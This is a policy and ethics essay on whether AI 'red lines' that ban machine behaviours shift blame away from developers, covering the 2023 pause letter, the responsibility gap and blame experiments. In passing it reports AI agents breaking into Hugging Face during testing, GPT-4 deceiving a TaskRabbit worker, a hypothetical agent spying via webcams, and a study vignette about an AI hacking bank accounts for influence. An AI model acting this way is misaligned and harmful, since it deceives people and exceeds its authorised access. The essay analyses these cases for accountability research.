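# Do prohibitions on AI behaviour shift responsibility from companies and states to machines?

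## The argument and the terms it uses

An AI red line is a limit on artificial intelligence that its proponents want nobody to cross, whatever the benefit. Since 2024 scientists, former heads of government and campaign groups have pressed states to write such limits into international agreements. Some of the limits apply to people and institutions, such as a ban on governments using AI to score their citizens' conduct. Others apply to the software, such as bans on AI systems copying themselves without permission, breaking into computers or deceiving the people who oversee them. Critics, many of them scholars of AI ethics, object to the limits on software. They argue that a rule about what a machine must not do treats the machine as an agent, and so takes attention and blame away from the companies and governments that build and use it. Proponents answer that banning a behaviour places a duty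 on whoever develops or deploys the system.

The dispute is hard to follow because "responsibility" has several meanings, and because the critics' objection combines claims about language, psychology and law in one sentence. Different evidence is relevant to each claim.

### Uses and behaviours

The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an appeal launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025, define red lines as "specific prohibitions on AI uses or behaviors" too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. A use prohibition describes something people or institutions must not do with AI. The usual example is social scoring. The software may be able to rank citizens, but an authority that uses it for that purpose breaks the rule. A behaviour prohibition describes something an AI system must not do, and the usual example is self-replication. Stuart Russell, a computer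 scientist at Berkeley, and eight co-authors worded this prohibition as follows in *AI red lines*, a World Economic Forum article of March 2025: "AI systems must not autonomously create copies of themselves."

Russell and his co-authors justify the second category, forbidden behaviours, with cases in which no human asks for anything wrong. For example, someone gives an AI agent a legitimate task, and the agent finds that spying through webcams would help. A ban on using AI for surveillance does not obviously cover the user, who never requested any, but a ban on the behaviour applies whatever the request was. Russell and his co-authors also expect regulators to penalise forbidden uses after the event and, for forbidden behaviours, to set design requirements before release as well.

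Drafters differ on whether to write the same prohibition as a rule about behaviour or about use. Russell's group lists impersonating a human as a behaviour, while the organisers of the Global Call list it as a use. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a September 2025 post by other proponents on the OECD's AI policy site, includes both a rule that nobody may direct a system to impersonate a person and a rule that no system may claim to be one. The harm is the same, but the addressee (the person, firm or state that bears the duty and answers for a breach) changes. According to the post, the use version limits users and deployers (those who put a system to use), while the behaviour version requires developers (those who build or train it) to show that their systems will comply. If so, this is a problem for the critics, because the rule about the machine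 places a greater burden on the company that made it. Some drafters add a category for dangerous capabilities, as in The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026).

The critics do not oppose bans as such. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, has its own list, *Bright-Line Rules That Restrict the Most Harmful AI Uses Wholesale*. It includes bans on using AI for emotion detection, social scoring and denying health insurance claims. These rules prohibit uses, and they too leave out who must comply. "AI cannot be used to deny health insurance claims" does not mention insurers, though it is easy to tell that the rule is meant for them.

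### Four meanings of responsibility

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four senses of "responsibility" in 1968, and later writers have adapted his list. Four senses matter for red lines: causing a harm, deserving moral blame for it, being legally liable for it, and having to answer to the public for it. A thought experiment in Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) helps distinguish them. A lift in an office tower learns from the building's traffic how to cut waiting times. One day it leaves an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. He misses a business meeting, and the delay costs a good deal of money.

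We can say the lift caused the delay without accusing anyone. Moral blame requires intention, knowledge or control, according to *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021), and perhaps no engineer intended, knew about or controlled that half-hour delay. Legal liability depends on the jurisdiction. Under strict liability, a court can make a manufacturer pay for a defective product however careful it was, but Matthias gave German law as an example of a system in which nobody might be liable for the executive's loss.

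Public accountability is a relationship in which an actor owes a forum an explanation of its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci take this definition from Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration. Bovens had public bodies in mind, but a company in front of a regulator or a parliamentary committee is in much the same position. It may owe an explanation even if it did nothing wrong and has nothing to pay.

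The claim that red lines "shift responsibility to machines" is trivially true if "responsibility" means causation, since a system that copies itself causes the copying. People disagree about whether naming the machine as the cause reduces the blame, liability or public questioning that the humans behind it face.

### Three claims in one objection

The oldest strand of the critique is that harms "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) used those words to introduce its *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, a reply to a 2023 letter that called for a pause in AI training. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published a fuller policy version in *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026). Anthropomorphism means describing or treating a machine as if it had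 human traits such as intent, wishes or guilt. The Brookings argument consists of three claims, each of which can be true or false independently of the others.

One claim is that the rules are worded as if machines were agents, which anyone can check by reading them. "AI systems must not" makes software the grammatical wrongdoer, and Brookings would rather have statutes use verbs such as "detect", "classify" and "score" for software and keep "decide" for the human or institutional act that has legal or material effects. The claim does not hold for every text, however. The organisers of the Global Call phrase their self-replication example as a ban on developing and deploying systems that can replicate without human authorisation, and the implied subject of that ban is a company.

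The perception claim is that such wording lowers the blame people assign to firms and states. It became a common charge in the summer of 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. A commentator in Fortune (2026) wrote that talk of AI "going rogue" is convenient for the companies if the public comes to believe that the agents act autonomously. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, went further in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, arguing that OpenAI can "absolve themselves of any responsibility" by ascribing autonomy or intent to its models. Ann Dooms, a professor at the Brussels university VUB, likewise thinks that anthropomorphism shields the company's technical blunders from scrutiny. The word "rogue" is also in dispute. The Foundation for American Innovation's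 *On the Loose* (2026) applies it to the same incident in a fairly modest sense, to mean that the agents got into Hugging Face without any human's knowledge or approval.

Khlaaf and Dooms may be right about the companies' motives but wrong about how the public assigns blame. A reader who blames the machine more may blame OpenAI as much as before, or even more for having built it. To support the perception claim, a study has to measure how much people blame the company, because a rise in blame for the machine proves little.

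The legal claim is that rules worded this way leave firms and states with weaker duties. This could happen through the text itself, if a ban doesn't say who must comply and a firm then argues that it is not liable because the AI acted on its own, which lawyers might call the autonomy defence. It could also happen before a law is drafted. The legal scholar Kate Klonick argued in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed It* (2026) that self-serving hype about rogue AI steers regulators toward the wrong fixes. If she is right, careful drafting would not help much, because legislators would be drafting the wrong law. Brookings makes the legal claim in general terms but concedes that many US state laws already name who must test, disclose and monitor.

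The wording claim does not entail either of the others. A safety standard might include the rule that a toy must not shed parts small enough to choke a child. The toy is the subject of that sentence, but no parent concludes that the toy is to blame or that the manufacturer is not responsible. The critics can reasonably reply that nobody is tempted to think a toy wants anything, whereas people readily see minds in software. Brookings cites the "Eliza effect", the finding from the 1960s that users credited a simple pattern-matching program with empathy. This reply makes the perception claim plausible but does not establish it. It would take experiments to find out how strong the temptation is and whether it takes any blame off the company.

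The inference from wording to legal responsibility fails in a similar way. Suppose a statute says that no AI system may replicate itself without authorisation, and fines the developer of any system that does so, however careful the developer was. The wording treats the machine as the actor, as critics fear, but the developer is strictly liable. Now suppose a statute instead says that no person may instruct an AI system to replicate itself. This wording addresses people, as critics want, but a developer whose system copies itself unprompted has not broken the law. Public perception can also differ from the law, as when a court orders a company to pay while most of the public blames the bot. The two may influence each other over time, since voters who blame machines might demand less of companies, but that is a further causal claim that needs separate evidence.

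### The reply

Software cannot obey a statute or be punished, so a rule about its behaviour can only bind people. A building-code rule that a roof must not collapse under snow is an instruction to builders, and proponents read behaviour prohibitions the same way. In their World Economic Forum article, Russell and his co-authors want developers to provide high-confidence guarantees of compliance, as nuclear and aviation firms do, with fines or liability after a breach. *AI governance through global red lines* places the obligation "squarely on the developer". IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which came out of a series of dialogues among AI scientists, likewise puts the onus on developers to demonstrate that their systems will not cross the lines. Under this duty, the developer has to show before release that the system will stay within the limit.

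The reply seems correct as far as it goes, but even if "only people can be bound", it doesn't follow that any particular person is. Russell and his co-authors also write of a shared accountability in which developers, deployers and end users all bear responsibility, and a regulator could struggle to identify a defendant from that description. The reply therefore succeeds for rules that name an addressee, but for those that don't, it gives little assurance that anyone will be held responsible.

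### The responsibility gap

Both sides rely, in opposite ways, on the older philosophical problem of the responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and no human seems to meet the usual conditions for blame. Matthias derived it from the principle that we can hold a person responsible only if she had control, meaning that she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among alternatives. With ordinary machines, the operating manual determines who had control. The operator is responsible while the machine works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible when it does not. Sometimes nobody is responsible. If a technician on Earth steers a Mars vehicle through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole, we consider the loss an accident.

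Matthias then supposed that the vehicle could learn. It stores images of terrain it has crossed, judges new ground by its resemblance to the old, and drives itself into the hole. The operator didn't command it to go there, and the programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the vehicle acted on experience it gathered on Mars. Matthias argued that nobody had enough control to be held responsible, and that such cases will multiply as learning machines spread. He thought society must either give up these machines or face the responsibility gap, and he considered giving them up unrealistic.

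Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the argument to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that knowingly bombs soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers may have warned the army of that risk, and the more a weapon chooses for itself, the less they can predict or control what it does. The commanding officer accepted a risk, as he would in ordering artillery fire, but if the weapon really chooses its own targets, it is unfair to punish him for its choice. Punishing the machine makes no sense because it cannot suffer. Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone who can be held responsible for each death, so he concludes that armies should not deploy such weapons.

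Philosophers have challenged the idea of a responsibility gap in several ways. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever a robot does. Others, including Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, find the gap unremarkable, since bridges sometimes collapse with no one to blame and we accept this if the engineers took every reasonable precaution. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that nobody has yet settled what counts as reasonable precaution for AI, so the bridge comparison assumes an answer to that question. They also think that Matthias and Sparrow described only a gap in moral blame, and that this gap is not entirely new, since large bureaucracies and companies have long spread decisions across so many people that no single person seems culpable.

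Matthias suggests in a footnote that a manufacturer who cannot be held responsible for the half hour on the 34th floor, which nobody could have predicted, might still be responsible for selling lifts of that type without properly advertising the dangers.

Critics of red lines worry that companies could use the responsibility gap as an excuse. On Sparrow's reasoning, the more autonomous a machine is, the less its makers and commanders answer for it, so a company benefits from persuading people that its product acts alone. Khlaaf denies that the models have autonomy or intent of that kind, and says basic engineering practice would have prevented the break-in. Proponents of red lines argue that because there may be nobody to blame after the event, or blame may come too late to matter, the law should demand proof beforehand, while people can still decide whether to release the system. Sparrow's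 own conclusion supports them somewhat, since he took machine autonomy very seriously and still ended with a prohibition that binds armies, which shows that believing in autonomous machines does not by itself excuse anyone.

### Where the evidence lies

The 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training bears mainly on the wording claim, because critics objected to how it described AI even though it addressed its demand to laboratories. Only the experiments on blame test the perception claim directly. The Beijing statement from the IDAIS dialogues and the Global Call also test the wording claim, and whether they name an addressee matters for the legal claim. Russell's proposal that developers prove their systems safe is the best test of the reply, because it is the most developed attempt to turn a prohibition on AI behaviour into a duty on a company. Evidence on the legal claim comes from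 statutes (the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53) and from disputes in which someone blamed the machine, such as those over an Air Canada chatbot and over Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. California's AB 316, a law about the autonomy defence, belongs with those disputes. The 2026 intrusions bear on all three claims, because journalists, companies and officials had to decide within days how to describe what the agents had done and whom to question about it.

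## The 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training

The dispute over how to describe AI reached a wide public in March 2023 with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their largest models for at least six months. The institute, a non-profit founded in 2014, works on large-scale risks from new technology. The letter was dated 22 March and became public on 28 March, two weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-4. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories the next day, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and by 5 May the letter had 27,565. Stuart Russell also signed it, and he and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had advised the institute's staff on the text.

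The institute addressed its first sentence to "all AI labs". It wanted them to pause training of every system more powerful than GPT-4, in a way outsiders could verify, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, outside experts would audit them, and any system built under them would have to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute's longer-term proposals included regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of large stocks of computing power, watermarks for synthetic media, public money for safety research and "liability for AI-caused harm".

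Critics objected less to these requests than to the description of the technology that came before them. The institute wrote that the labs were racing to build "ever more powerful digital minds" that nobody, including their creators, could "understand, predict, or reliably control". It asked whether we should let machines fill our information channels with propaganda, whether we should automate away all the jobs, and whether we should develop nonhuman minds that might one day outnumber and replace us. It said such decisions must not fall to "unelected tech leaders".

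### The Stochastic Parrots authors reply

The letter's first footnote cites sources for the claim that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" poses profound risks. The first source listed is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by the linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. Its title compares language models to parrots that string probable words together without understanding them. Gebru, who lost her job at Google in a dispute over the paper, was unhappy that the letter cited it. In remarks quoted in Computing's *'AI doom' letter sparks a backlash*, she said one of the paper's main points was that claiming language models have "human-competitive intelligence" is itself one of their biggest harms.

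The four authors answered on 31 March in a statement on the website of DAIR, the research institute Gebru had founded. They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, and had themselves proposed watermarking in 2021, but they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the useful parts.

They argued that descriptions that exaggerate what software can do and give it human traits deceive people into believing that a sentient being produced the text on the screen. People then trust the output too readily and credit the software with agency that belongs to someone else. They wrote, "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders."

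That last sentence would be true even if nobody had mistaken a chatbot for a person. The authors cited their 2021 paper for the claim about deception and offered no measurements.

The critics wanted regulation that holds builders accountable. They argued that companies should have to make clear when people are looking at synthetic media, and to document and disclose their training data and model architectures. The firms that build and deploy tools should be responsible for making them safe, and builders should answer for what their products put out. The critics also wanted the people most affected to have a say, including gig workers, artists whose work companies had taken and migrants facing automated border surveillance. They objected to the idea that society must "adapt" to AI. In their view, companies choose to race for larger models because it is profitable, and talk of an approaching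 future hides the people making those choices.

### Where the argument came from

The argument was more than 25 years old by then. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* that computers were making it harder to find anyone who would answer for harm. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, restates the four barriers she described. So many people contribute to a system that nobody is plainly at fault. Developers dismiss errors as inevitable "bugs". Software firms keep ownership of their programs while disclaiming liability in the terms of service. And people use the computer as a scapegoat.

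Nissenbaum argued that scapegoating works because people who have found one explanation for an injury tend to underestimate the part that humans played. Computers are easy to blame because they have taken over tasks that people in positions of responsibility used to do. She compared the mistake to blaming a shooting on the bullet, which causes the wound but has no intentions. Cooper and colleagues add that developers and commentators make the mistake easier when they call machine-learning systems intelligent. They even object to "accountable algorithms", a slogan popular with reformers, because it holds the algorithm accountable instead of its developers, owners and operators.

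Only the scapegoat barrier involves treating a computer as an agent. The other three can protect a company even if everyone describes its software as a tool, and liability law addresses at least one of them, which is that a company can own a program without being liable for the harm it causes.

Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist who has led AI ethics teams at Accenture and Twitter, coined the term "moral outsourcing" in 2018 for the way technologists shift responsibility for their products onto the products themselves. In a talk that year, she pointed out that nobody says "my racist toaster", yet people speak of racist AI, which excuses whoever built it. In an interview with Info-Tech Research Group, she gave the more recent example of headlines announcing that an AI model erased a company's database, when reporters would write that almost any other product had failed. Her examples in the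 notes to the podcast Future Around & Find Out are layoffs and refusals of medical coverage, where the employers and insurers who bought the software shift responsibility onto it.

The 2021 paper added a reason why people make this error more often with language models than with other software. Readers assume that fluent text comes from someone who means it and can answer for it, so they imagine an author behind a language model's text even though there is none.

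The economist Dan Davies gave the wider pattern its best-known name, "accountability sink", in *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), published a year after the reply to the letter. The term describes an arrangement that sends a decision where nobody can take the blame for it. An airline clerk who turns away a passenger under a policy she did not write and cannot change is part of such an arrangement. The policy deflects blame even though nobody thinks it has a mind, which suggests that much of the problem would remain if people stopped describing AI as if it had a mind.

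Software may also attract blame to companies. In *It's much easier to hold computers accountable*, Masley observes that OpenAI is condemned each time another ChatGPT user loses touch with reality, while the anonymous people who feed one another's delusions online go unpunished. A big company's product has a known owner who can change it under pressure. Masley agrees that nobody should use computers to dodge accountability, but he thinks this is generally hard to do. He and Nissenbaum could both be right, because he compares companies with anonymous strangers, while Nissenbaum compared computers with the professionals they replaced, who had names and job titles.

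### The charge and the letter's text

The critics have a good case about the wording, because the Future of Life Institute called language models "minds" without arguing for the word. Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on the same day as the DAIR statement, responded to the accusation of hype but defended only the claims about capability. The institute argued that systems were becoming more general, that many leading scientists thought human-level AI achievable, and that several labs had made it their stated goal. That is a fair reply to people who thought the letter overrated the technology. It does not answer the criticism about agency, because a model far more capable than GPT-4 would still be a product that a company had chosen to build and sell.

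Still, the letter's grammar is less one-sided than the critics implied. In the sentence about digital minds, the labs are the ones acting, by racing to develop and deploy them. The questions that follow are a bigger problem, only partly because of how they describe machines. Their subject is "we", so "Should we automate away all the jobs" attributes to all of humanity a decision that particular employers will make, using technology bought from particular companies. The remark about unelected tech leaders partly corrects this.

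The letter's phrase about systems that no one can understand, predict or control is probably the one most useful to a company in court. Matthias made knowledge and control the conditions of responsibility, so a developer could quote the letter in its own defence. The institute concluded instead that a lab should not train a system it cannot control, and that a lab that knowingly does so is at fault. Bender disputed the premise. According to Computing, she argued that language models are not black boxes, that companies can limit them by choosing their data and adding guardrails before launch, and that outsiders could understand them if companies disclosed how they were made. If she is right, a company cannot plead ignorance, but even if the institute was right about the technology, the company would still have to explain why it proceeded.

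The letter includes "liability for AI-caused harm" in a long list of proposals but does not specify who should pay. Four months earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Liability Position Paper* (2022), a response to draft European rules, had recommended strict liability for high-risk and general-purpose systems. Three weeks after the letter, the institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) proposed that developers of general-purpose AI be strictly liable for harm to individuals, property, communities and society. Where a developer had explicitly or implicitly authorised a deployment, the developer and deployer would be jointly and severally liable, which means that a victim could recover the full sum from either. The paper also recommended that independent auditors certify powerful systems before release, and only if the developer could demonstrate that it had taken appropriate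 measures against the risks.

This is much more specific than the proposal from Gebru and her co-authors, who wanted builders to be accountable for outputs but described no legal mechanism for it. The duties that the institute's programme would place on companies were at least as strict as those its critics proposed.

The same policy paper contains the kind of language they complained of. The institute asked whether a harmful decision is the fault of the developer, the deployer, the owner, the end-user "or the AI system itself". It also retold an episode from OpenAI's testing, in which GPT-4 got a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring freelancers, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. The policy paper describes the system as "explicitly deceiving a human". The institute's FAQ, published two weeks earlier, had said that GPT-4 "could be prompted into tricking" the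 worker, which implies that a person prompted it. In November 2023, *FLI position on adapting non-contractual civil liability rules to artificial intelligence* (Fernandez, 2023) called for a liability framework that "guarantees the accountability of AI systems", almost exactly the wording that Cooper and colleagues had criticised. Yet the proposal concerned the liability of companies. Between March and November 2023, the institute therefore used phrases that treat software as the culprit while also demanding that its makers be held liable.

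The policy papers only partly answer the charge. Far more people read the letter than the papers, and anyone who read only the letter would have learned that labs should stop training but not that they should pay for damage. The Future of Life Institute also confirmed in its FAQ that it was not asking for a ban on systems already on the market, so a company could have fully complied with the pause without answering for anything its current chatbots did. The DAIR authors wanted duties attached to those chatbots. No major lab agreed to the pause and no government imposed one, so although it was clear who was being asked to act, none of them came under any duty.

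### The complaint about present harms

Much of the anger in 2023 came from a different objection, that the letter dwelt on imagined catastrophes and ignored people whom AI was already hurting. The DAIR statement listed the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data, the flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, made a similar point about each of the letter's risks. The Future of Life Institute replied that discrimination, misinformation and damage to workers concerned it too, that it had supported the EU's AI Act, and that nobody has to choose between the two sets of problems. The DAIR statement was right about data and working conditions, but it overstated its case in saying that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, since the watermarking it had just praised is a measure against synthetic media.

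This argument is about priorities and need not involve blaming machines. People blame machines for present harms too. In 2020 British officials used an algorithm to assign school grades after the pandemic cancelled exams, and the public protested that the algorithm had got it wrong. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, called it a "mutant algorithm". An editorial in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2021), drawing on the AI ethicist Joanna Bryson, objected that the program had almost certainly done what people specified, and that those people had diverted responsibility to the machine and kept their jobs. The claim that they kept their jobs was too strong, because the head of England's exam regulator resigned within two weeks of the results, even though there was an algorithm to blame.

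The columnist Kenan Malik combined the two objections in *Moral Outsourcing from Humans to Machines* (2023), which opens with the arrest of Randal Quran Reid, a young Black man whom Georgia police stopped on warrants for thefts in New Orleans. The case against him was based on a mistaken facial-recognition match. It fits poorly with the slogan that accountability lies with builders, because police who had only used the software decided to seek a warrant. A rule that bound only developers would not cover them.

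### What the critics say now

Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna expanded the attack on hype into a book, *The AI Con* (2025), which treats predictions of AI doom and AI utopia as two forms of the same sales pitch. Gebru's best summary of the point about responsibility appears in She Writes AI's *Warnings Ignored*, a newsletter post from early 2026. When people talk of something so powerful that it has its own agency, she is quoted as saying, "we are asking the machine to be ethical". The post lists a video interview, a TED talk and an Associated Press story as sources but doesn't match the remark to any of them, so the remark's date and context are uncertain. It is a sharp criticism of behaviour prohibitions that don't specify who must comply, but it fits the pause letter badly because the institute made its request to the labs.

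Gebru returned to the letter in November 2026, in an interview with the journalist Gil Duran titled *The REAL danger of AI (w/Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026). She said that a group of men writes something like it every few years, and mentioned a similar letter the institute had organised in 2015. She hears a coded message in these warnings, that the result will be utopia if "the good guys" control the machine and apocalypse if anyone else does. She connected the latest warnings with the stock-market flotations OpenAI and Anthropic were planning and the defence contracts they wanted.

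This accusation is in some tension with the earlier one, because a company that presents itself as the only safe keeper of a dangerous machine is claiming control over it, and will find it harder to claim later that the machine acted alone. The two accusations are compatible if the public grants the company power and never demands an explanation. The accusation about motives fits some signatories of the 2023 letter better than others. Musk had launched his own AI company, xAI, by that summer, but many of the other prominent signatories were academics with no model to sell. All of them had signed a letter that denied tech leaders the right to decide.

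The argument has recently moved to whether an AI system should be a legal person, able to own property, sign contracts and sue. Brakel (2026), in *Should AIs be people too?*, a post on the Future of Life Institute's site, reports growing support for the idea, including a proposal for "non-human corporations" from Argentina's president, Javier Milei. A bioethicist writing in Undark (2026) calls the likely result "responsibility laundering". Chowdhury describes how it might work. If a chatbot were a person, it would no longer be a product, so a bereaved family could not sue its maker for selling a faulty one. The maker could also argue, as employers sometimes do, that its "employee" had acted outside its instructions. The 2023 letter does not call for legal personhood, which could defeat the strict liability that the institute has been requesting since 2022.

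## Experiments on whether describing AI as an agent changes who is blamed

Psychologists and computer scientists have run several experiments that come close to testing the critics' perception claim, that describing AI as an agent lowers the blame people assign to companies and states. Participants usually read a short made-up story in which an AI system helps to cause harm, then rate how responsible each party is. The researchers vary the story slightly between groups and compare the ratings.

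Suppose a delivery company's software sends a van down a closed road, where it hits a cyclist. One group reads that the company "used a routing program", and gives the company 80 out of 100 for blame and the program 0. Another group reads that "the AI decided" to take the closed road, and gives the AI 60. If the second group still gives the company 80, the wording has added blame to the machine without reducing the company's. To support the critics' claim that blame shifts, the second group would have to give the company a lower score than the first.

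The wording of the question can make the company's score appear to fall. If the researchers had asked both groups to divide 100 percent of the blame between the company and the AI, the company would have received all of it in the first group and about 57 percent in the second (80 out of 140), although both groups consider the company equally blameworthy.

### Tool or agent

In 2018 Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait generated by an algorithm, for $432,500. The money went to Obvious, a Parisian art collective, although it had apparently made the picture with lightly altered code by a 19-year-old artist, Robbie Barrat. Obvious's publicity said that an artificial intelligence had managed to create art. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment based on the case. One version of its vignette described the AI as a tool used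 by a human artist, and the other described it as an artist that acted independently. Judging by the reported statistics, about 320 people took part, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which pays people for small online tasks.

Participants rated the responsibility of the AI, the artist who trained it, the technologist who wrote the learning algorithm, the curator who chose the picture and the crowd whose work it learned from. When the AI was described as an agent, they gave more responsibility to the AI and the technologist and less to the artist. The shifts were roughly 0.3 to 0.4 of a standard deviation, which psychologists consider small to medium. When participants split $400,000 in prize money or fines among the humans, the agent description again reduced the artist's share and increased the technologist's. The pattern was the same whether the art sold at a prestigious auction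 or broke copyright law.

The artist here is in roughly the position of a deployer, and the technologist in that of a developer. The agent wording therefore took responsibility off the artist but put more on the technologist, who built the system. That supports the critics if they are worried about deployers, but it is close to the opposite of what they predict for developers. It is also unclear how much of this was due to language, because the agent version also changed what the AI did, as Epstein and colleagues acknowledge. A reader who learns that an artist did less of the work may sensibly give that artist less credit.

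*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) is closer to a test of language alone. Participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system by responsibility, before and after reading passages about AI. The scenarios ranged from a student who copies a wrong answer to a person who runs a misinformation campaign. The effects on opinion were modest. Rankings have the same weakness as percentage shares, because a company can drop from first to second when people blame the machine more, even if no one blames the company less.

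### Giving the machine a personality

*Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* (Kawai, Miyake and colleagues, 2023) summarises earlier experiments showing that people blame a human-like robot more than a machine-like one for failing at a task, and blame a robot more if it seems to act on its own. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) examines whether the humans then get less blame. It opens with a 2020 scandal at Stanford Medical Center, where only seven of more than 1,300 resident doctors received a place in the first round of Covid vaccinations. The hospital's leaders blamed a "very complex" algorithm. Protesters chanted "Algorithm sucks", but some also carried signs saying they did not trust "them".

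In Joo's first study, 180 people read stories based on real incidents, such as a photo app that labelled Black people as gorillas, and divided responsibility among the programmer, the company, the government and the AI. On average they assigned 40 percent to the programmer, 35 to the company, 17 to the government and 8 to the AI. Participants who rated the AI one point higher on a seven-point scale of how much mind it had assigned about 4 percentage points more responsibility to the AI and 3 fewer to the company. This is only a correlation, and because the shares had to total 100 percent, a larger share for the AI had to reduce the share left for the others.

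Joo then ran two experiments in which some participants read about an AI with a personality. In the first, with 163 participants, some versions described the AI as Tay, a tall 30-year-old man with a dog, whose favourite film is Star Wars. In the second, with 101 participants, an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old was described as Tony, who plays the guitar and can make intentional decisions. Participants rated each party's fault on a separate scale in the first experiment, and again divided 100 percent among the parties in the second.

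| Average fault | Plain AI | AI with a personality |
|---|---|---|
| **Separate scales, 1 to 7** | | |
| AI | 2.36 | 3.03 |
| Programmer | 5.78 | 6.13 |
| Company | 5.63 | 6.04 |
| **Shares of 100 percent** | | |
| AI | 5.8 | 10.2 |
| Programmer | 22.5 | 25.4 |
| Company | 29.5 | 23.2 |

On the separate scales, the AI's fault rating rose. The company's average also rose, by 0.4 points, though that may be chance. The 95 percent confidence interval for the company's change runs from a fall of 0.04 points to a rise of 0.83, so this experiment nearly rules out the drop that the critics predict.

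When participants in Joo's experiment divided 100 percent of the blame, the company's average share fell by six points. The AI's share rose by only four points and the programmer's by nearly three, so this is not clear evidence of scapegoating. The evidence that the company's share fell is also weak, because Joo's one-sided test gave a p-value of 0.045, and the more usual two-sided test would give about 0.09.

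Joo concludes that the results depend on how one measures blame and urges caution. An earlier study by Dong and Bocian found a similar discrepancy. Joo suspects that people don't distinguish the parties' roles well when they rate each party on a separate scale. For the perception claim, though, separate scales seem the better measure, because a voter who is angry at a chatbot doesn't have to be less angry at its maker. The experiment also gave the AI a far stronger personality than any statute or headline would. If describing an AI as having a dog and a favourite film doesn't lower the company's score, the phrase "AI systems must not" probably won't either. However, Joo collected the data in early 2022, before ChatGPT, and participants in both conditions saw little mind in the AI.

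### Drivers and other users

The evidence that AI takes blame off people is stronger for users than for companies. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) told 746 people about a driver at a junction in poor visibility, with another car approaching from the right. An AI assistant was either off or actively warning the driver, by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. Participants rated responsibility on a scale from −100 to 100. When the cars crashed, the driver's rating was 28 points lower with the assistant active than with it off, and the AI's was 47 points higher. When the driver avoided the crash, the driver's rating was 43 points lower and the AI's was 137 points higher, so the AI gained far more credit than blame.

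Participants did this even though they described the assistant as a tool, and it made no difference whether the assistant spoke or vibrated. The results weaken the hope, expressed in the Brookings report, that describing AI in more mechanical terms will keep responsibility with humans.

In a follow-up with 194 people, Longin and colleagues replaced the AI with an ordinary warning system and report no shift of responsibility. But the driver's average rating still fell by 17 points, with a confidence interval of about 6 to 29, so some of the effect may come from having any warning device. They did not ask about the carmaker in either study.

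*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports that after a bad moral outcome, people hold a human more responsible if the teammate was an AI than if it was another human. Despite the apparent contradiction, this is compatible with Longin and colleagues' finding because the studies made different comparisons. Longin and colleagues compared a driver who had an AI's help with one who had none, whereas the team experiment compared an AI teammate with a human one. An AI may take some of the blame, but less than a person in the same job would.

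Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, found something similar with a crime. They ran five studies with British and American participants about an AI that hacks bank accounts. In one version, the user tells the AI to make money by hacking. In another, the user asks only for money, and the AI chooses to hack. In the third, the AI decides that money would increase its influence and hacks the accounts on its own initiative, which is close to what journalists mean by an AI going rogue. About 160 people each read one version and rated the parties from 0 to 100.

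The user's blame was 87 in the first version, 50 in the second and 49 in the third, while the AI's was 47, 74 and 73. Blame moved from user to machine, though each was rated on a separate scale. However, the user asked for a crime only in the first story, so participants had good reason to blame the user less in the others. Ratings were almost the same in the rogue version as in the one where the AI merely picked a criminal method. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that a person chose to hack banks after an AI asked for money, that person scored 94 for blame, against 74 for an AI that had done the same thing.

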